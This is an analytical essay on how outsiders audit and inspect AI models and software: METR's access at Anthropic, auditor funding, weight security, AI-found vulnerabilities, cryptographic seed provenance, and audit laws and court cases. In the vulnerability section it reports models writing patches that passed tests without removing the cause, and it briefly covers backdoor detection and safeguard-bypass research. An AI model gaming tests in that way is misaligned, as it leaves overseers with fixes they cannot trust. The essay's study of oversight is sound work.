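Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work, promising METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would work in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, though the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

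The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding may matter more for a company's safety rules, since such thresholds are meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

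A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

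The review with the weakest formal rights was published in full, while the study with much stronger rights lost most of its best evidence. This makes sense because auditors with deeper access see more trade secrets, and the public has to take more of their report on trust. METR's disclosure rights help because they let readers know which conclusions they can't check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

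Another team could make up for some of the missing evidence by examining the same material and reporting whether it agreed. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would reduce what the company gains by hiding bad news. Financial auditors can do this when a client withholds records.

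### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues would accept fees from the company at the lower assurance levels if the auditor discloses them. From AAL-2 upwards, they also want auditors to have other sources of income, and at AAL-3 the money would have to come from someone other than the company. They propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

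METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. At the rates in the table, that would pay for between 118 and 236 AAL-1 audits, or up to 71 at AAL-2, though METR also has other research to fund. Money is therefore not its most obvious constraint, but METR still has something to lose by offending AI companies because it needs their permission to do its best-known work.

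Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic's decision to engage the consulting firm Accenture, alongside METR and SecureBio, may conflict with it. In December 2025, Accenture agreed to a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude.

### Keeping the secrets in

Every outsider with access to a model's weights could leak them or have their computer hacked. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive either time, but an organisation that holds several rival companies' secrets is an attractive target.

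Auditors don't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model, including retraining it, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Because the weights are large, limiting outgoing data protects them well. If auditors can take out one gigabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years. Running tests inside protected hardware can also hide the auditors' questions from the company.

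Brundage and colleagues add methods from company mergers, where buyers must examine a rival's secrets before the deal is certain. A small "clean team" reads the most sensitive files, often on monitored computers or in the owner's building, and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Companies can also split an audit so that no single person sees everything.

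None of this works as well for ideas. A method that makes training twice as efficient might fit in a paragraph, and an auditor who has read it will still know it when she changes jobs. Contracts and waiting periods can discourage her from passing it on, but limits on outgoing data can't stop her.

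## Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

Companies limit what auditors may publish partly because they fear helping attackers. A description of a system can help intruders find its weaknesses, but it also lets honest experts find and repair them. Which effect is larger depends on the product, especially on how quickly its owners can fix it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the enemy should be able to capture the system without causing its users any trouble. Cryptographers now say that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a lost key in minutes, but to replace a design it has to re-equip everyone who uses it.

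The principle covers only what designers should assume, so a company can follow it and still keep its design private. Attackers then have to spend time and money working the design out. This secrecy won't stop a determined intelligence agency, but it may lead ordinary criminals to choose other targets.

In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, showed how evenly the two effects can balance. In his model, a large program contains many hidden flaws. After testers have searched for *t* hours, the remaining flaws turn up at a rate of *k*/*t* per hour of searching, where *k* is a constant. Suppose secrecy makes everyone's search *λ* times slower. The testers' work is then worth only *t*/*λ* hours, so they leave more flaws behind, and an attacker working at full speed would find them at a rate of *λk*/*t*. But secrecy slows the attacker by the same factor, so the attacker's actual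 rate is

(1/*λ*) × (*λk*/*t*) = *k*/*t*

which is the same as if the program had been open.

Secrecy rarely slows attackers and defenders equally. The maker's own staff can read secret source code, but customers and volunteers can't. Secrecy therefore suits a maker with plenty of good testers and harms one that needs outside help.

### How many people look

Publishing a design does little good if nobody competent reads it. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but hardly anyone worked on it full-time.

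Experts can miss serious flaws in a published design. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a public competition, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Researchers using an Anthropic model then found an attack that significantly weakens it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that the attack affects no system now in use. Because the design was published before anyone relied on it, the mistake did little harm.

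### Web services, firmware and silicon

A web service runs on its operator's machines, so engineers can repair a flaw once and protect every user within hours. Firmware takes longer because the maker has to release a signed update and each owner has to install it, often by restarting machines that customers are using. Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it is manufactured.

In 2018, two groups of researchers published the same flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw was in start-up code stored in permanent memory, so a corrected chip could fix new consoles but not the millions already sold. Both groups had found the flaw independently, even though the code was secret.

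*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck on flaws that attackers exploited. The median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A firmware update that takes six months to reach a data centre is therefore too late for more than half of the flaws that attackers use. The repair times in the table are rough.

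| Product | Who can repair it | Time to repair | When to publish the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service | The operator | Hours or days | At any time, if the operator can respond quickly |
| Firmware | The maker, then every owner | Weeks or months, and never on neglected devices | Before release, holding back details of new flaws until owners have a fix |
| Silicon | Nobody; the maker can only change later chips | Years, until owners replace the chip | Before manufacture |

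A chip maker that publishes its RTL before ordering the masks can still fix any flaws reviewers find. Publishing later is riskier, but buyers who learn of an unfixable flaw can guard the machines more closely or buy a different chip.

### A record number of flaws

AI has greatly increased the number of readers that code can have. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

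The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so when the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. VulnCheck lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 so far, while 1.4% of the 2025 total would be about 670.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton 2026, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, in *Google*), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Attackers have clearly gained something, but on two of the three counts, exploited flaws grew much more slowly than the number of flaws defenders know about.

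The Cisco researchers expect the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right and someone fixes the disclosed flaws, the danger will be temporary and the benefit lasting.

### The backlog of repairs

The best public record of repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers (Poireault 2026, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

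Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, as patched. This is the better measure of repair because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

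Even by Anthropic's figures, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

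Many of those reports may not describe real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Outside security firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Skilled reviewers and people who can write a sound fix are both scarce. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit it, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

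Curl responded by disclosing more. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Reports of serious flaws still go through a private channel. This division seems sensible, since minor flaws are of little use to attackers and a small project benefits a lot from help with fixing them.

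When a flaw must stay secret for a while, Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding's details as a commitment and reveals the details later (Anthropic 2026, *About this dashboard*). The hash doesn't show what the company has left out of the ledger or when it discovered the flaw, because the dates come from its own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data (Schneier 2026, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*), and people still have to trust the company about the roughly 30,000 findings not yet in the ledger.

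### Whether closed code is still hidden

Publishing only binaries gives a company limited protection against people who use AI to find flaws in its products, because anyone who buys the product has the binary, and experts could take binaries apart long before AI. A security update makes this easier, since an attacker can compare the old binary with the new one, see which instructions have changed, and work out what was wrong. Google's analysts think that attackers may be using AI to automate such comparisons. Every security update to a closed product therefore discloses something about the flaw it repairs, and owners who install it late are exposed to attack.

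It is harder to say how well models can find new flaws in binaries. CyberGym gives models source code, so its scores don't show how well they do without it. Microsoft's monthly fixes rose from about 100 before June 2026 to 1,415 in October, but this doesn't show it either, because Microsoft can search its own source code. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed software only where Anthropic has permission to study it.

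In February 2026, the software company Quesma directly tested whether AI models could find back doors hidden in compiled programs, using standard reverse-engineering tools. The best model found the back door about half the time, and many models also raised false alarms about clean programs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best detection rate in late 2026 is probably higher.

A closed binary therefore still slows attackers, but by less each year. Code that never leaves the operator's servers is much better hidden, because an attacker has to break in before taking it apart. Makers of closed software also keep an advantage, because they can run the strongest models on readable source code before they ship the binary. If a maker doesn't do this, its customers can't easily do it themselves, and their only protection may be a confidential review like those cloud companies now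 request for firmware.

### The unexplained seeds

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns a system's design, but a long-running dispute about American encryption standards shows that people may also need to know how that design was chosen.

In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each of the most widely used ones has an equation of the form

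*y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 3*x* + *b*

where the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The choice of *b* matters because some curves are much easier to break than others. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* describes several weak classes that researchers had discovered by then.

The standard derived *b* from the hash of a published number, called a seed, to show that nobody had picked *b* for a bad reason. Anyone could repeat the calculation, but the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which didn't explain them. If the agency had known of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until it got a weak curve, and the published calculation would still have been correct.

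People had good reason to worry, because the NSA did put a back door in another standard, a random number generator called Dual EC (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). The generator used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a curve. Whoever chose the points could know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and could use it to predict all later output after seeing a little of it. In 2007, two researchers showed that this was possible, but no one could tell from the published standard whether anyone knew *d*.

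Attempts to trace the seeds' origin failed for years. The NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas remembered hashing a joke, something like a request to give him and a colleague a raise, but he couldn't recall the exact words. NIST told Steve Weis in 2019 that it had no records (Weis, in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). Solinas died in 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding the original words.

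Weis and nine colleagues at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, using an internal Claude model (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Solinas had misremembered. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the computer's clock time. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). For P-256, the most widely used of these curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program reached the published seed on its 1,842nd try.

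This greatly reduces the room for cheating. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. That makes

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2<sup>30</sup> choices

The discovery rules out an attack that two cryptographers proposed in 2017, because that attack needed about 2<sup>70</sup> choices. It doesn't rule out a weakness shared by one curve in a million, since a billion choices would include about a thousand such curves. But a weakness that common would probably have come to light in 25 years of study. Valsorda has found no good explanation for why the standard leaves out about half of the seeds that seem to qualify.

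### Publishing how a component was made

The NSA could have prevented most of this suspicion in 1997 by publishing a few lines of code and a clock time. This would not have helped attackers, because the curves are public and contain no secret key. Keeping that record would have been much easier than reconstructing it. The reconstruction succeeded partly by luck, because the seeds came from a standard generator started from a clock, which left a limited number of possibilities to try. If Solinas had rolled dice, which would have been more random, nobody could have shown where the seeds came from.

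Publishing a method doesn't rule out manipulation if its designer could have chosen among many methods. In 2005, a German group called Brainpool derived its seeds from the digits of π and *e*, which nobody can manipulate. But *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) shows that a designer can still choose the constant, the hash function, and how to combine them. Twenty choices between two reasonable options give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million, enough that a designer could expect to find one with a one-in-a-million weakness. It is safer to publish the whole method first and then feed it a random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later public lottery.

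When an AI developer publishes only its finished weights, outsiders can examine the numbers but not learn how the developer arrived at them. Cryptographers were in the same position before 2026. To guard against hidden back doors, a developer can commit to a random seed before training, and that seed too could come from a public lottery.

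## Laws that compel, permit or block inspection

If a developer refuses to publish how it made a model, an inspector needs a law that requires the developer to disclose this, or at least one that lets her take the product apart without the developer's help. Lawmakers passed or amended several such laws in 2026, but contracts, secrecy rules and trade agreements still limit what inspectors can do.

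### What European regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides inspection between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, and the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to the developer's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, as far as they need it for their work. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has found that checks based on the data and documentation aren't enough to judge this.

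Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An annex to the Act allows access to them, but only for the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale, and again only after they have exhausted other means.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's written answers are not enough to establish compliance, or if the Office is investigating risks to the EU as a whole. The Office can request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including source code. This seems broad enough to cover white-box access, though a developer might contest that. The Office can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

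Under Article 78, everyone who handles this material must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The public will therefore usually see a regulator's conclusions but not the best evidence for them, as happened with METR's study of Anthropic's research.

Authorities have little ground to demand source code before December 2027. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it lets them demand the code only to check compliance with the high-risk requirements. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first major amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July. It postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

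The AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Office among the changes. So for now, European inspectors can demand more from chatbot makers than from makers of hiring software.

### American states and outside audits

American states have mostly asked developers to describe their own safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report, with each new model, how involved outside evaluators were. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the law does not require audits.

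New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Lawmakers dropped this requirement in March 2026, before the Act took effect. They also removed its special protection for employees who report dangers, a kind of protection that California's law provides.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. It entitles the auditor to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that she work on its premises and take no notes or copies away. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make her fee depend on the result.

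According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit checks only whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor's materials include model weights. An auditor who only has to confirm that the company ran the tests it promised may not need them.

The company must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted version, so an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may see more than the state does.

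All three states' laws cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and they impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 passed the threshold, but GPT-5 reached two-thirds of it and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 about a seventeenth.

California enacted two further AI laws in September 2026, both about auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The register will come with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. But SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

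A bipartisan federal draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, these companies would face more frequent audits, but Illinois might have to suspend its own law before the first audit. The Chip Security Act would add a separate duty to detect chip diversion.

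| Law | Who examines | What they can see | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documentation and data, with source code as a last resort | In force, but most high-risk requirements start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or its experts | The model, including source code | In force |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor required | Whatever the developer publishes or reports | In force |
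| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | Whatever the developer publishes or reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Audits start in January 2028 |

### The right to take a product apart

An inspector with no power to demand anything can still buy a product and study it. The main American trade-secret statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, prohibits getting a secret by improper means such as theft or bribery, but expressly excludes reverse engineering from those means. An EU directive from the same year allows people to observe, disassemble and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to.

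Since 1984, a separate American law has given the owner of a chip layout ten years' protection against copying. Section 906 of the copyright title of the US Code makes an exception for anyone who reproduces the layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the circuits and ideas in it. An inspector who photographs a chip layer by layer under an electron microscope can rely on this exception.

A competitor can lawfully study a closed chip and use what she learns in a chip of her own, but she can't simply fork it, because her chip's layout must be original. In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), AMD argued that it had reverse-engineered a rival's chip and pointed to the records of its development work. It lost because the jury found that it had copied part of the layout.

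Section 906 doesn't entitle anyone to the original layout file, which Puschner's group needed for its comparison. It also offers no defence against a patent claim. None of these rights helps much with a hosted model, because the customer receives only the model's answers, and the provider's terms of service restrict what she may do to get them.

### Copyright law and AI researchers

American copyright law can also hinder researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. An exemption has covered good-faith security research since 2015.

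In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a similar exemption to study the trustworthiness of generative AI, including bias. The Justice Department supported the idea, but the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office took the concerns seriously but found too little evidence that section 1201 was the obstacle. Researchers mostly feared that companies would close their accounts or enforce their terms of service, and an exemption would not have prevented either. It was also unclear whether using a prompt to get around a chatbot's safeguards counts as bypassing a lock.

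The current exemptions last until October 2027. If the next round follows the previous timetable, supporters of a new AI exemption would submit their main evidence around the end of 2026. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the law had stopped someone from examining an encrypted model inside a product that person owns, such as a phone or a car. The encryption is plainly a lock, and the maker can't stop the research by closing an account.

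Researchers who test hosted models need protection from the companies that run them. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A company can't easily distinguish a researcher who tries to extract bomb-making instructions from a criminal who does the same, so the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vet the researchers. This would also stop companies from admitting only researchers friendly to them.

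Such promises are voluntary, and a company could withdraw them after an embarrassing result. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and research on bias may not count as security research. A statute could bar such lawsuits and explicitly protect research on bias.

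### Trade secrets, contracts and patents

Information is a trade secret if its secrecy gives it economic value and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. Publishing them permanently ends the protection, while a confidential inspection leaves it intact, so companies have much more reason to resist publication.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses secrets that the company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. But federal law protects a person, such as an employee, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law.

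Contracts can remove rights that other laws grant. The terms of many AI services forbid customers to reverse-engineer the model. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an American appeals court enforced a software licence with a similar ban, although copyright law might otherwise have allowed the reverse engineering. European law, by contrast, voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from observing how a program works, or from decompiling it where necessary to make another program compatible.

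A contract can obstruct forking. The licence for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, forbids users from decompiling the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for other companies' chips. A developer can still recompile her own source code for AMD's accelerators, but the licence rules out translation, the easier route, for programs she has only as binaries.

Patents make inspection easier and forking harder. To get a patent, an inventor has to publish a description good enough for skilled people to reproduce the invention. Others need permission to make or use the invention, usually until 20 years after the application, even if they came up with it independently. American courts recognise almost no exception for research. Some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, include a patent licence from the contributors. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention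 patents.

### Trade agreements and source code

A government may also have promised other countries not to require access to source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, covers software owned by companies from the other two countries. No member may require access to that software's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in the code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

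The exception covers only specific cases. Canada could demand code from an American AI company that it was investigating, but it would probably break the agreement if it made every foreign developer submit code for approval before selling a product. The exception names regulators and courts, so a law that made foreign companies show their code to private auditors would also be open to challenge.

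The clause doesn't mention weights, and a file of learned numbers is not source code in the ordinary sense. A company could argue that weights express an algorithm, but the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Governments therefore seem freer to demand access to a model's weights than to the program that runs the model.

In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a similar rule in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Newer European agreements keep the rule but widen the exception. The digital trade agreement that the EU and Singapore signed in May 2025 lets regulators and certification bodies see source code before or after a product goes on sale. This suits the AI Act, under which certifiers do much of their work before sale.

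### India's smartphone standards

In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering 83 security standards for smartphones. The standards would let Indian laboratories examine makers' source code and would require companies to notify the government of major software updates before releasing them. Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi objected privately. MAIT, an industry group that represents them, said that companies couldn't hand over the code because of secrecy and privacy, and that major countries elsewhere didn't require it.

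The head of India's IT ministry told Reuters that the government would consider legitimate concerns with an open mind. The ministry then denied seeking source code and described the talks as routine consultation. Both accounts could be partly true. The standards dated from 2023, so officials may have been discussing a document that contained the demand before deciding whether to impose it.

India's trade agreement with Britain, signed in 2025, restricts demands for source code, but it protects British companies, and none of these four companies is British. Even with the code, the laboratories would have needed reproducible builds to confirm that it matched the software on the phones being sold.

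### Why a court accepted Claude as a supply-chain risk

A government can also refuse to buy a product it doesn't trust. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an American agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Its definition of risk, which the D.C. Circuit set out in the Anthropic case, covers anyone who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or deny its use.

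The case depended on what "manipulate" means. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and he declared Claude a risk on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the supporting memorandum cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, as well as an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the latter was a misunderstanding.

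Two of the three judges held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic's restrictions counted as manipulation even though they were open and well-meant. Anthropic's assurance that it had no kill switch didn't change their minds, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the majority wrote that the Department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had said that, leaving aside the kill switch, the Department would still be worried about an unpredictable model (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

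The majority identified a real form of dependence, but it read the law very broadly. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and regularly replaces old models with new ones, so almost any of them could count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law more narrowly because of neighbouring words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Department also kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

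The ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its opening brief that a second designation rested on a different statute. A California court set that designation aside in August, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute the California court's conclusions under that statute's narrower definition.

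### Whether a spare copy would help

Customers who depend on a supplier's software sometimes use escrow. A neutral agent keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer after an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the serving code, the settings and any separate filters. The agent should run the deposited system and compare its hashes with those of the version in use. Otherwise, the customer might not discover until an emergency that something is missing. The Banbury inspectors found that something was missing when they first tried to build Huawei's software.

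A customer can also run its own copy from the start, and may negotiate the right to retrain it. These arrangements address different fears.

| What the customer fears | Escrow | A copy the customer runs | A copy the customer may retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier closes down or ends the service | Helps after a delay | Solves it | Solves it |
| The supplier changes the model without warning | Preserves the old version | Lets the customer decide when to update | Lets the customer decide when to update |
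| The model refuses a task | No help | No help | Often helps |
| The model falls behind newer ones | Helps only if the supplier deposits new versions | Helps only if the supplier delivers new versions | Slows the decline |
| The model behaves unpredictably | No help | Allows more testing | Allows more testing, but retraining can add faults |

If Anthropic had no kill switch, the Department already had much of the benefit of a customer-held copy. The majority still upheld the exclusion, so a copy in escrow probably would not have changed the outcome.

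The right to retrain would have addressed more of the Department's concern, as Perplexity's fork of R1 suggests. But Anthropic would have had to let the Department remove the restrictions Anthropic was defending. The Department could avoid that dispute by retraining an open-weight model such as Ergo, though it would then be using a model some months behind the best.

Escrow and retraining can't make a supplier keep producing models the customer wants. A contract can require the supplier to hand over each new version, but the supplier still decides how to train it. The majority had a point here, because a customer that wants the newest model has to accept some continuing influence from its maker.

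Escrow is more useful to customers who mainly fear losing access. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its latest models, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). A foreign company with its own copy of the models could technically have kept using them. An American escrow agent would have helped less, because the same government could forbid it to release the weights abroad.

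Suppliers have good reason to be wary of letting customers keep a copy of a model, because each extra copy is another that someone can steal. Running the model only inside a trusted execution environment would not remove the risk, because the customer would own the machine and could use an attack such as TEE.fail. For now, a supplier that allows a copy has to trust the customer with the weights.
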